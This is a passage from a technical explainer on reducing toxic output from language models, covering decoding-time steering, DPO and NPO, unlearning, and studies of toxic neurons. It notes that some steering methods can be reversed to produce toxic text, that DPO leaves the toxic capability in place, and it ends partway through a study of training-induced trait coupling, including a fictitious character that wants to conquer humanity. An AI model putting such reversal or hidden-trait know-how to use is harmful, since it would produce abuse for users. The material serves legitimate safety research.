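DExperts and proxy-tuning apply the same arithmetic at every token, which has two weaknesses. The helper models score only the next token, but a harmless word can lead into a sentence that will almost certainly end in an insult. The correction also runs when nothing is wrong, so it changes text that would have been acceptable. Other decoding-time methods try to estimate how the finished text will turn out, or change the base model's output only when there is a reason to.

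### The ideal rule

Suppose a developer wants the base model's own writing, but only the part of it that ends up acceptable. At each step the program should then draw from P(v | text so far, ok), the probability of token v given that the finished text is acceptable. Bayes' rule turns this into

P(v | text so far, ok) = P(v | text so far) · P(ok | text so far, v) / P(ok | text so far).

The denominator is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

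new P(v) ∝ P(v) · P(ok | text so far, v).

The program multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will end acceptably if the model writes that token next.

As a made-up example, take a model that continues "My boss is" with "such" 60% of the time and "always" 40% of the time. After "such" it writes "an idiot" in 95% of cases and "a gentleman" in 5%. After "always" it writes "busy" in 95% of cases and "whining" in 5%. If "an idiot" and "whining" count as insults, the first step gives:

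| Next token | Base model | Chance of an acceptable ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| always | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

At the second step, the insults have no chance of an acceptable ending, so the program never picks them. The result is "always busy" 93% of the time and "such a gentleman" 7% of the time. A developer would get the same proportions with rejection sampling, which means letting the base model write many sentences and throwing away the insulting ones. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out how wasteful this can be. Here it would discard 59% of the sentences.

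A rule that only checks whether the next word is offensive would still choose "such" 60% of the time, and an insult would almost always follow.

DExperts looks ahead to some extent, because its anti-expert should give "such" a higher probability than its expert does if toxic comments often use the word this way. If the two were perfect models of toxic and harmless comments, Bayes' rule would make the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's proportional to the *odds* of a harmless ending, which are the chance of a harmless ending divided by the chance of a toxic one. But odds exaggerate small differences between safe words. If one token leads to a harmless ending 98% of the time and another 99% of the time, the odds are 49 and 99. At alpha = 2, DExperts would favour the second token about fourfold, while the ideal rule would favour it by 1%.

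### GeDi and FUDGE

Nobody can calculate the chance of an acceptable ending exactly, since it depends on everything the model might write next. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, estimate it with a small language model that has learned to write two kinds of text, depending on a code in front. They run this model twice at each step, once with the code for harmless text and once with the code for toxic text. If L⁺ and L⁻ are the probabilities that the two runs give to the text so far plus a candidate token, and both kinds of text are equally common, then

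P(harmless) = L⁺ / (L⁺ + L⁻).

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under the harmless and toxic codes. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.01 under the harmless code and 0.09 under the toxic one, a text that continues with "idiot" has a 0.10 chance of being harmless. If "teacher" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the chance is 0.75. Two runs, one with each code, score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for each candidate, more than 20,000 times.

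GeDi departs from the ideal rule by raising the probability to a power greater than one, which steers harder, and by removing some of the candidates with the lowest probabilities. It also adjusts for text length, so each new token counts for less as the text grows. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters scored the toxicity of GPT-2 XL's text at 1.45 without GeDi and 1.17 with it. Their rating for language quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. In the DExperts experiments, however, GeDi's text had by far the highest perplexity of the main methods. One difference between the tests is that Krause and colleagues always took the top token, with a penalty for repetition, while the DExperts experiments sampled tokens.

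FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts. A 20-token training text yields 20 examples, one for each of its beginnings, all with the complete text's label. The classifier therefore learns to predict the label before the text is finished. During generation, it scores the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, and FUDGE multiplies each token's probability under the base model by the classifier's probability, as in the ideal rule.

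Yang and Klein tested this foresight on poetry. GPT-2 Medium had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE generated "pretty" instead of going straight to "clear", which put "clear" on the tenth. Yang and Klein stress that FUDGE can't guarantee success, because its classifier makes mistakes and it considers only the top 200 tokens.

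PPLM uses a small classifier to adjust the base model's internal state, updating it up to ten times per token. It therefore took 3.116 seconds per token with GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.095 for GeDi and 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone.

### Summarising the possible continuations

FUDGE needs a new classifier for each kind of unwanted text. A model of the continuations themselves could be used to check for any property, but there are far too many continuations to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion continuations of only two tokens.

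*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a *hidden Markov model* as a summary. This much simpler text generator is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, typically 4,096 in the paper's GPT-2 experiments. Each state sets the probabilities for the next token and the next state. Because the text that follows depends only on the current state, a program can calculate the chance of an acceptable ending by working backwards from the end.

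Imagine just two states, calm and angry, and suppose that only the last token can be an insult. The calm state writes an insult 1% of the time and the angry state 40% of the time. A calm state stays calm with a probability of 0.9, and an angry state stays angry with a probability of 0.8. One step before the end, the chances of an acceptable ending are

calm: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

angry: 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.678.

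The program repeats this for earlier steps and stores the results so it can reuse them for each new text. If the probability of a calm state, given the text so far, is 0.7, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.951 + 0.3 × 0.678, or about 0.87.

However, a hidden Markov model captures the preceding text poorly. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave one the beginning "they fired the coach after just one", its predictions were almost the same as with "employee" in place of "coach". Their method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), therefore uses the base model to encode the preceding text. A small added layer converts the base model's internal state into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's states, and the hidden Markov model only predicts what may follow. This makes "season" and "game" more likely after the "coach" beginning.

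For detoxification, they trained the hidden Markov model on 10 million texts of up to 32 tokens from GPT-2 Large and combined it with a simple toxicity classifier. They tested it on continuations of ordinary length and on continuations of 1,000 tokens, for which it looked 128 tokens ahead:

| Length and method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
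| Short, GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| Short, plain hidden Markov model | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| Short, LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 Large | 0.369 | 0.226 | 13.74 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 tokens, LTLA | 0.156 | 0.006 | 13.65 | 0.77 |

The paper uses inconsistent names for the second measure. Its most detailed table labels it toxicity probability for the short texts, and the figures for the long texts appear to be for the same measure.

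Looking ahead evidently works well here, but LTLA's better handling of context adds very little, since the plain hidden Markov model did almost as well. The classifier was also trained on scores from the Perspective API, the same tool used to grade the results. Untreated GPT-2 Large scored 0.254 in this test and 0.520 in the DExperts test, so the conditions must have differed and the two tests' figures aren't comparable.

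The results for long texts are harder to interpret. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a model many more chances to produce an insult than a short one, yet untreated GPT-2 scored slightly lower on the long texts. Perhaps a single insult has little effect on the score of a long passage, in which case a low score doesn't rule out an occasional insult.

LTLA took only 1.14 times as long as the base model alone, because it reuses the base model's calculations. Its effect was smaller on Qwen2-VL, a newer model that describes images. On a collection of hateful memes, an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered Yidou-Weng and colleagues' measure of maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.224, and LTLA lowered it to 0.188.

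### Removing only the tokens that lead somewhere bad

Multiplying by the chance of an acceptable ending still changes the probabilities whenever the chances differ. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose a filter that leaves safe choices alone. The *value* of a token, V(v), is the chance that the finished answer will be safe if the model writes that token and then continues without help. The developer chooses a threshold c, and the new probabilities are

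P(v) / Z if V(v) is at least c, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. With c = 0.5, the filter would remove "such" from the earlier example. If two tokens have values of 0.98 and 0.99, it changes nothing.

The program first draws one token as usual. If its value is too low, the program draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none does, it uses the one with the highest value.

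An intervention is needless if the base model would have produced a safe answer anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If p is the share of safe answers to a prompt, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p,

and for a set of prompts one averages the last fraction over the safe answers. A count shows why. Suppose a model answers a prompt 1,000 times, 900 times safely and 100 times unsafely, and c is 0.2. Wherever the value falls below 0.2, more than four out of five continuations end unsafely. For every safe answer that reaches such a point, there must be at least four unsafe ones, and there are only 100 unsafe answers altogether. The filter can therefore disturb at most 25 of the 900 safe answers, or 2.8%. The limit is useless for prompts that mostly lead to unsafe answers. With p = 0.2 and the same threshold,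 it is 100%.

This proof assumes that the program has the true values. In practice, a small neural network estimates them from the base model's internal state, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold, c, from sample answers. They collect safe answers from the base model, record the lowest estimated value in each, and set c so that only a chosen share of the answers, such as 5%, would fall below it. The limit then holds on average even if the estimates are poor, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the prompts used to set c. Poor estimates do make the filter less effective at improving safety.

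On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that includes many harmful requests, the results were:

| Permitted share of needless interventions | Answers left unchanged | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

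Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe. The strictest limit on needless interventions, 5%, brought no improvement, and a clear improvement required letting the filter change up to a quarter of the safe answers. Even at the 5% setting, the filter changed 17% of all answers. At most about 4 percentage points of that were safe answers, so it must have changed most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. This can happen with a low threshold, because a token can pass even if the answer will probably still be unsafe.

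The filter's main advantage is that its answers stay closer to the base model's than those of three earlier methods, which changed every answer. All the methods used the same value estimates, so the comparison isolates how each one applies them. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the earlier methods or somewhat better on two collections of prompts, and had no advantage on the third.

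Einbinder and colleagues also added random errors to the value estimates. Their filter produced more safe answers than another method, Controlled Decoding, in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, they ran Controlled Decoding at the weakest of the five settings they had tried elsewhere, which probably helps explain its lower scores.

Filtering with the true values can't make answers less safe on average, but individual answers can get worse. When someone asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the base model declined and suggested safer topics, but the filtered version began to describe one. The same model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, labelled the training answers and graded the results. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with its safety labels in 91.4% of 280 cases.

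### Ignoring an expert that is unsure

A correction can also be needless because the helper model has nothing useful to contribute. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, study this in computer code, where the unwanted text is a security flaw. An earlier method, CoSec+, lets a small security expert propose each token. If B is the base model's probability for the proposed token and S is the expert's, CoSec+ accepts the proposal when

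B / S > 0.3,

and otherwise draws a token from the base model. The rule accepts an unsure expert too easily. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.2. If the expert is confident and gives it 0.9, the ratio is 0.22 and the program rejects the proposal. If the expert is guessing and gives it 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the program accepts it.

CoGATE adds a test before this rule. It uses the expert only if the expert's most likely token has a high enough probability, and otherwise uses the base model alone. A second version bases the test on *entropy*, a measure of how widely the expert's probability is spread over all tokens.

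To see when the expert helps, Hu and colleagues stopped the base model partway through writing programs, continued from the same point with and without the expert's token, and compared 25 completions of each. Thresholds around 0.1 made the programs worse on average. Thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and above 0.9 the expert had almost no influence.

The most demanding benchmark, CWEval, requires programs that both work and avoid a particular security flaw. With ten attempts per task, the scores were:

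| Base model | No steering | CoSec+ | CoGATE, top probability | CoGATE, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | 27.9% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| StarCoder, 7 billion | 29.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 41.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

The entropy version did best on all six models in the study, but it was not always better on other tests. With the smallest StarCoder, it reduced the share of secure programs on a more familiar set of flaws from 40.9% without steering to 37.7%, while CoSec+ reached 56.4%. Hu and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximise the CWEval score, although they used separate tasks to do so.

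The gate mattered most when sampling was more random. At the most random setting, CoSec+ lowered the scores of three of the six models compared with no steering, while CoGATE with entropy raised the scores of all six.

DExperts doesn't have quite the same flaw, because the predictions of its expert and anti-expert cancel out if they are uncertain in the same way. If they are uncertain in different ways, the correction would be mostly noise. A similar gate might help in that case, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

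### Steering with a table of word counts

All of these methods require training. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, which replaces the helper with a table of token scores. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in texts with the wanted property and in texts without it. A token's score is the difference between the logarithms of its odds in the two groups, divided by an estimate of that difference's statistical error so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores. During generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their weights by about 4.5.

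When An and colleagues used SWAI to make Llama 3.1 rewrite news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers, a judge model classified the text at the intended level 84.53% of the time, compared with 37.11% when Llama was given only a written instruction. A bonus of 1.0 was too weak and reduced SWAI's score to 64.67%. Bonuses of 2.0 or more also gave worse results, because they pushed the model towards words that fit the level but not the sentence. The instruction, GeDi and DExperts all did little better than chance on this task, so these baselines may not have suited it.

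The results for toxicity are much less convincing. SWAI's accuracy was 78.33%, slightly above the 76.92% for DExperts, but the test included steering both towards and away from toxic text. When the goal was toxic text, SWAI produced it only 38.46% of the time, compared with 58.28% for DExperts. Prompting alone never produced toxic text when the goal was harmless text, so the test could show little improvement in detoxification.

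The table also shows how crude word counts are. The 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include many swearwords, but also "you", "her", "woman" and "black". The 50 most typical of harmless text include "government", "million" and "company". Steering towards harmless text would therefore favour the vocabulary of business news and make mentions of women and Black people less likely. A fixed score for each word also treats "her" the same in "he grabbed her" and "he thanked her". Word counts should work better against a verbal tic, because the word itself is unwanted.

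Like DExperts, SWAI also works in reverse, as An and colleagues acknowledge, and misusing it takes no training at all.

### Costs and access

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per token | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | Fine-tune a small model on labelled text | Two runs of the small model | Token scores |
| FUDGE | Train a classifier on unfinished texts | Classify 200 candidates | Token scores |
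| LTLA | Generate 10 million texts and train a hidden Markov model | One cheap update | Token scores and internal state |
| Value filter | Grade 80,000 to 120,000 answers and train a small network | Little, unless it rejects a token | Sampled tokens and internal state |
| CoGATE | Train a security expert | One run of the expert | Token scores |
| SWAI | Count tokens in labelled texts | Look up scores in a table | Token scores |

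LTLA and the value filter take the least computation to run because they read the base model's internal state, so outsiders can't use them on a model that a company keeps private. GeDi needs only token scores, and Krause and colleagues released code for steering GPT-3 with it through OpenAI's interface. Reading the internal state also ties a method to one base model, so a developer who replaces that model has to train the estimator again.

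Looking ahead makes a method depend more on its estimates, because a mistake affects the choice of words long before any unwanted text appears. The safety judge in the value-filter experiments had instructions to mark every answer containing a slur as unsafe, even if it mentioned the slur only to explain that it was offensive. A network trained on those labels would learn to steer away from such explanations within their first few words. The limit on needless interventions would not prevent this, because it covers only answers that the judge marks as safe.

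## Preference training against toxic text and what it changes inside the model

Preference training changes a model's weights, unlike decoding-time methods. But researchers who compared models' internals before and after this training found that most of the mechanisms that produce toxic text remain.

### The DPO loss on one pair of continuations

Preference training fine-tunes a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual form is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The developer collects the pairs beforehand, so unlike Quark and PPO, DPO needs no new samples or grades during training.

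The method reuses the reward formula from emulated fine-tuning, in which r(x, y) is beta · log( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ) plus a constant that depends only on x, and P₀ is the original model. DPO adds an assumption about how people choose between two texts. The probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, for instance, people prefer the first text 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the constant cancels out. Substituting the reward formula and taking the negative logarithm gives

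DPO loss = −log σ( beta · log( P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ) − beta · log( P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Take the prompt "My neighbour is", with "a retired nurse" as the preferred continuation and "a worthless idiot" as the rejected one. With made-up probabilities and beta = 1:

| Stage | P(a retired nurse) | P(a worthless idiot) | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
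| Possible result A | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Possible result B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In result A, the harmless text has 1.2 times its original probability and the insult 0.25 times. The ratio of their probabilities has therefore risen by a factor of 4.8, so σ is 4.8 / 5.8, or 0.83, and the loss is 0.19. The last column, one minus σ, is the pair's weight in training, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the two texts. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text can degenerate without this weight.

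Result B has the lowest loss, even though the harmless text has become less likely. DPO only requires the insult's probability to fall by a larger factor than the harmless text's. The probability removed from both goes to other continuations, and the loss does not measure their quality.

In practice beta is often much smaller. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, uses 0.1. At that value, the pair in result A would still have a weight of 0.46. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the preferred text would have to gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is a factor of three per token for continuations of 20 tokens.

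### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO does to GPT-2 Medium. For each token it reads, this model keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Each of the model's 24 layers adds to this vector, and the final vector determines the logits. A candidate next token gets a high logit if its own vector points in a similar direction to the final vector.

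Much of what a layer adds comes from its 4,096 *neurons*. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the current vector, the neuron adds

m · v, with m = f(k · x).

The product k · x is large when x points the same way as the key. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values just below zero. The result, m, is the neuron's *activation*. If a neuron's value vector points towards swearwords, a high activation makes swearwords more likely.

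Lee and colleagues looked for such neurons in four steps:

1. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's final vectors. It was right 94% of the time on comments it had not trained on. Its weights form a vector that points in the direction of toxicity.
2. They compared this direction with every neuron's value vector and kept the 128 most similar ones.
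3. They looked up which tokens each value vector favours. One favoured swearwords, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".
4. They subtracted one direction at a time from the final vector while the model was writing.

The last step confirmed that these directions affect the text. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 after subtracting the probe's direction, and to 0.305 after subtracting the value vector of a single neuron instead. Perplexity rose only slightly.

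The directions also capture more than abuse. When the researchers reduced the 128 value vectors to a few main components, one component favoured sexual words, including several about women. They attribute this to the training comments and the model. Subtracting that component would presumably also discourage harmless sentences that use those words.

### DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place

For DPO, Lee and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally, and for the rejected ones they used PPLM and the probe to steer it towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Average toxicity on the provocative prompts fell to 0.208.

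DPO barely changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared them before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in exactly the same direction, and every value was above 0.99. The toxic neurons still had the same value vectors and could still push the model towards swearwords, but they activated less. DPO had shifted the vectors that reached these neurons, so they matched the neurons' keys less closely.

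This shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, came from tiny changes in many earlier neurons. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They still produced it because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses whatever it adds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by −0.01 in some direction. That change adds 0.001 in the positive direction. Ten thousand such neurons add 10, which is a thousand times the size of the change to any one value vector.

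The model's ranking of possible next tokens also shows that it still has some tendency to produce toxic text after DPO. Given the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", GPT-2's most likely next token was a swearword. After DPO, the most likely token was "it", but the same swearword still ranked third, so random sampling could still produce it. Lee and colleagues also showed that the model's toxicity can return to its original level, as expected if DPO had only bypassed the toxic neurons.

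### A later study finds the toxic neurons less important

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the earlier study, is a co-author. The team agrees with that study that DPO hardly changes the weights, but found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

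Their main tool was *activation patching*. They took the original model, set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, and left everything else alone. If those neurons were the main cause of the improvement, the patched model should be nearly as harmless as the DPO model. The researchers first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction, with these average toxicity scores:

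| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The original explanation therefore fits best for GPT-2 Medium, the only model the earlier study examined.

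The rest of the effect comes from small changes across the whole network. Some value vectors point towards toxicity and others point away from it, and each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, which gives four groups. With made-up numbers, where +1 means a value vector that points towards toxicity and −1 one that points away:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Activation after DPO | Change in toxicity |
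|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| +1 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| −1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Each change is small, but together they lower toxicity by 0.14. Lee and colleagues considered only neurons of the kind in the first row, which make up 6.9% of the neurons that became less toxic in GPT-2 Medium.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in two of the models. This is partly expected, because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of the network, and leave out the 42% to 48% whose contribution rose. The failure of the 256 toxic neurons to reproduce the effect is more informative.

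| Question | Lee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the weights change? | Very little, throughout the model | Very little, throughout the model |
| What lowers toxicity? | An offset that keeps toxic neurons from activating | Small shifts in neurons throughout the network that add up |
| How much do toxic neurons matter? | They are the main route | 2.5% to 24% of the effect |
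| Is the toxic capability gone? | No | No |

Both accounts describe many tiny changes that add up to a shift away from toxicity. They disagree about whether the shift works mainly by silencing a few neurons or by directly lowering the logits of toxic words. The patching results favour the second view. The earlier experiment, which subtracted a toxic neuron's value vector from the final vector, is compatible with this view because it shows that the direction matters, but not that the neuron normally supplies most of the component in that direction.

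Both studies measure toxicity along a single direction, which is a weakness. When Yang and colleagues split the direction into three components in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one component and away from it on another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic or anti-toxic therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose the direction.

Yang and colleagues also used their account to imitate DPO without any training. During generation, they changed the activations of just over half of the model's neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction lowered toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did on Llama and more than DPO did on the other three models, although the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia sentences than the DPO models' text. They then replaced the probe with the average difference between five swearwords and five friendly words, such as "hello" and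 "peace". With a slightly larger share of neurons, this version was less toxic than DPO on two models and more toxic on the other two.

Both groups suspect that DPO changes the model so little because the KL penalty discourages larger changes. The penalty preserves the model's ability to write, but it apparently also preserves the components that produce toxic text.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

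DPO needs a wanted text for every unwanted one, but some objectives use only unwanted texts. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by lowering log P(y | x) for each example instead of raising it.

Log P has no lower limit, so training can always gain more by pushing it further down. A probability of 0.1 has a logarithm of −2.3, and a probability of one in a million has a logarithm of −13.8. The push also grows as a token becomes less likely. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, so the push on the logit is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model already rarely writes, and because the same weights produce all of the model's text, this damages everything else it can do. Unlikelihood training avoids this problem because its push is proportional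 to p.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The model's usefulness on other questions soon fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish. Its forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement, because a model that had never read about those authors would still answer in sentences, not gibberish. Stopping early can help, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

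### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by taking the DPO loss and leaving out the preferred text. Their *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) minimises the average of

NPO loss = (2 / beta) · log( 1 + ( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )^beta ).

As the bad text becomes less likely, the fraction approaches zero and so does the loss, which can't fall any further. The training step for each example is the same as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by a weight:

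W = 2 · P(y | x)^beta / ( P(y | x)^beta + P₀(y | x)^beta ).

| Probability of the bad text, relative to the original model | Gradient ascent | NPO, beta = 1 | NPO, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | almost 0 | 0.02 |

With beta = 1, the push has almost disappeared once the text is a hundred times less likely than under the original model. With beta = 0.1, the same weakening requires the text's probability to fall to 10⁻²⁰ of its original value, which happens to a 20-token text if each token becomes ten times less likely. As beta approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Because NPO always compares against the original model, an insult that was already rare still gets the full push at the start.

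Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Logarithmic growth is still unbounded, so NPO greatly slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out.

Only versions of NPO passed the TOFU benchmark's test for forgetting 5% of its authors. At 10%, the only method that passed and kept the model useful was NPO combined with ordinary training on the facts to be retained. Surprisingly, this extra training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. It probably preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the content, so the model gave fluent but wrong answers, much as a model that had never seen the facts would. Models trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" tended to give that answer to questions about common knowledge as well.

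Bad examples also have to resemble the text that the model will write later. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained four models with gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples and used ordinary training to preserve their medical knowledge. The models stopped giving harmful answers to plainly worded questions but often gave them when the wording was unfamiliar. DPO generalized better to unfamiliar wording on all four models, which suggests that examples of wanted answers are worth collecting.

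Sasaki and colleagues propose listing what a model should keep instead of what to remove. Their method trains the model to make nearly random predictions on text it has generated, while also training it on medicine or mathematics. If its predictions for a question are close to random, the program returns a fixed refusal. This almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also removes every other ability, so the method suits only models used for a narrow task.

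### Training away the internal signal

If preference training leaves toxicity intact inside the model, a developer could try to train away the internal signal. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, REPO, that attempts this with the same kind of pairs as DPO. REPO trains a small added network to predict, from the model's internal vector at each token, whether the token comes from the toxic or the harmless continuation. At the same time, it trains the language model to make those predictions fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original ones.

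The reasoning is that the final vector determines the logits, so if the vectors for toxic and harmless continuations become identical, the model can no longer continue an insult differently from a polite sentence. On the smallest GPT-2, REPO lowered toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.151 for DPO. It also changed the toxic neurons much more than the other methods did, and mainly at the toxic tokens. The changes were less precise when the small network was given averages over several tokens instead of each token separately. Even if this network can't distinguish the toxic vectors from the harmless ones, they could still differ in ways it doesn't detect.

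Atil and colleagues had more modest success with larger models. Their loss function for deleting hazardous knowledge had cut toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They attribute this small reduction to toxicity being spread over many layers, with a different direction in each, whereas facts are stored in a fairly orderly way. In Llama 3.1, the toxicity directions of two layers usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

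They therefore trained a separate probe for each of nine layers, three early, three middle and three late. If h is a layer's internal vector at the last token of a toxic text and d is that layer's toxicity direction, the new loss is

Σ (h · d)², where the sum runs over the nine layers.

The loss is zero when no layer's vector has a component along its toxicity direction. The loss squares each component, so a component of 3 adds nine times as much to the loss as a component of 1, and training concentrates on the largest components. Training used toxic sentences from the ParaDetox collection as the unwanted examples and Wikipedia text to preserve the model's other abilities.

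The resulting drop in toxicity was 6% to 24%, measured on the same 1,199 provocative prompts that the DPO studies used. To weigh this against any loss of ability, Atil and colleagues multiplied the share of non-toxic output by a general knowledge test score corrected for guessing. For example, a hypothetical model with 30% toxicity and a corrected score of 0.5 would get 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

| Model | Original | Loss for hazardous knowledge (RMU) | Layer-specific loss |
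|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama improved substantially. Atil and colleagues' list of the models with the strongest gains includes Mistral, whose combined score rose by only 0.02, less than Olmo's. The grader, a classifier called TRuST, may also have inflated the results, because the probes were trained on the same collection of labelled text that the classifier comes from.

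The training did not remove the signal everywhere either. In Llama, the loss rose in some earlier layers and fell in later ones. In Olmo, it rose sharply in the late layers, and in Qwen, some late layers ended with very high values. In experiments on Llama, changing one or two layers had almost no effect, and which layers were changed mattered nearly as much as how many. A developer would probably have to find the right combination for each model.

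### Suppressing a side effect before it appears

NPO can also suppress behaviour that a model has never shown. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied cases where training a model to do one thing also makes it do another. They wrote documents about three fictitious characters with two traits each. Ducky explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The second character likes owls and acacia trees, and the third is interested in quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity.

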